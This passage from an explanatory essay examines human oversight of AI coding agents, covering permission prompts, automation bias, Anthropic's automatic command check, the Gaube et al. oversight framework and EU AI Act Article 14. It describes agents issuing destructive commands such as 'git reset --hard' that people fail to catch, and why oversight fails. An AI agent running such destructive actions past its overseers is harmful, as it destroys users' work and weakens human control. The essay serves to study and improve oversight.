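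A filter that blocked every action it flagged would stop 89% of dangerous actions without asking anybody. If the user can overrule it and catches only 30% of the dangerous actions it flags, the share stopped falls to about 27%. Letting her overrule the filter makes sense when she has information it lacks, such as whether she wanted to delete an old database. It can make the system less safe if she approves flagged actions as readily as she approved everything else.

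Anthropic's experiment compared ordinary manual approval with an automatic check. It did not test whether the testers would have done better if they had seen fewer prompts or had to state their reasons. Researchers could compare these remedies by randomly assigning users to ordinary prompts, prompts that require a reason, or a small number of filtered prompts. They would need to count both the dangerous commands that users caught and the harmless ones they refused.

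Reducing approval prompts also moves human judgement to the end of the task. Anthropic reports that users on business plans who use its automatic check submit about 25% more code changes. Those who adopted it may have been more productive anyway, but somebody still has to review the extra code. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

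### What effective oversight requires

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out what a person needs in order to oversee any AI system. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having someone in the role is not enough. They describe monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, as in the signal detection account used throughout research on supervision.

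The framework lists three conditions for monitoring and two for intervening. The right-hand column applies them to a person who approves an agent's commands.

| Condition | What it means for someone approving commands |
|---|---|
| Information is available | The prompt shows what the command will affect |
| She detects the relevant cues | The dangerous part stands out among routine text |
| She interprets them correctly | She knows what the command would do here |
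| She is able to act | She has the skill, the authority and the willingness to refuse |
| Intervention is feasible | She can stop the action in time and at an acceptable cost |

Permission prompts can fail on the first condition, however careful the user is. Programmers use the command "git reset --hard" to return their files to an earlier saved state. It is harmless if they have saved all their changes and destroys work if they have not, but the text of the command is the same in both cases. Anthropic's automatic check looks for unsaved changes before deciding whether to allow the command. A person who sees only the command cannot tell whether it will destroy work. Showing her a list of the files that would lose changes would help more than asking her to be careful.

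Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight of single outputs in real time from two broader kinds. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system, its users' training or the way they work. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. An experiment like Anthropic's can show that users miss most of the dangerous commands, which a user cannot discover by approving commands one at a time. People responsible for systemic oversight can run such an experiment and then change or remove the approval prompts.

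Like Kahneman and Klein's account, the framework requires a judge to have valid cues and the ability to read them, and it includes feedback on past outcomes as a way to improve that ability. It adds the judge's authority to intervene and the personal drawbacks of intervening, which matter a great deal at work. A programmer whose manager rewards her for the number of changes she completes has a reason not to stop an agent, even if she suspects a mistake.

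Gaube and colleagues tried out a template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two people with formal responsibility for oversight would each leave it to the other. This shows that the template can help an organisation find gaps on paper, but not that using it reduces harmful errors. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be impossible for some systems in which many agents work together, and that these may need limits built in before anyone uses them.

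### Automation bias in European law

The European Union's AI Act explicitly names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, in *Article 14* (European Commission), which applies only to high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand their capacities and limits and to "remain aware" of this tendency, particularly when the systems provide information or recommendations for decisions people make.

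These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The standalone group includes systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants could fall under Article 14, while one that builds an online shop normally would not.

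Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the duty to make people aware of automation bias falls on providers and does not adequately address the bias's causes in design and context. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the employer decides how many approvals a person must handle per hour and whether she may take the time to refuse one. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce.

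The engine-fire and life-support experiments give reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough, because people who knew of the risk still checked too little. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output and override it, but a company could satisfy the wording on automation bias with a warning that changes very little.

Providers of AI and organisations that use it already have a separate duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, as Data Protection Report notes. As part of these measures, an employer whose staff supervise agents could plant a few dangerous commands among those the staff review, then show them which ones they missed.
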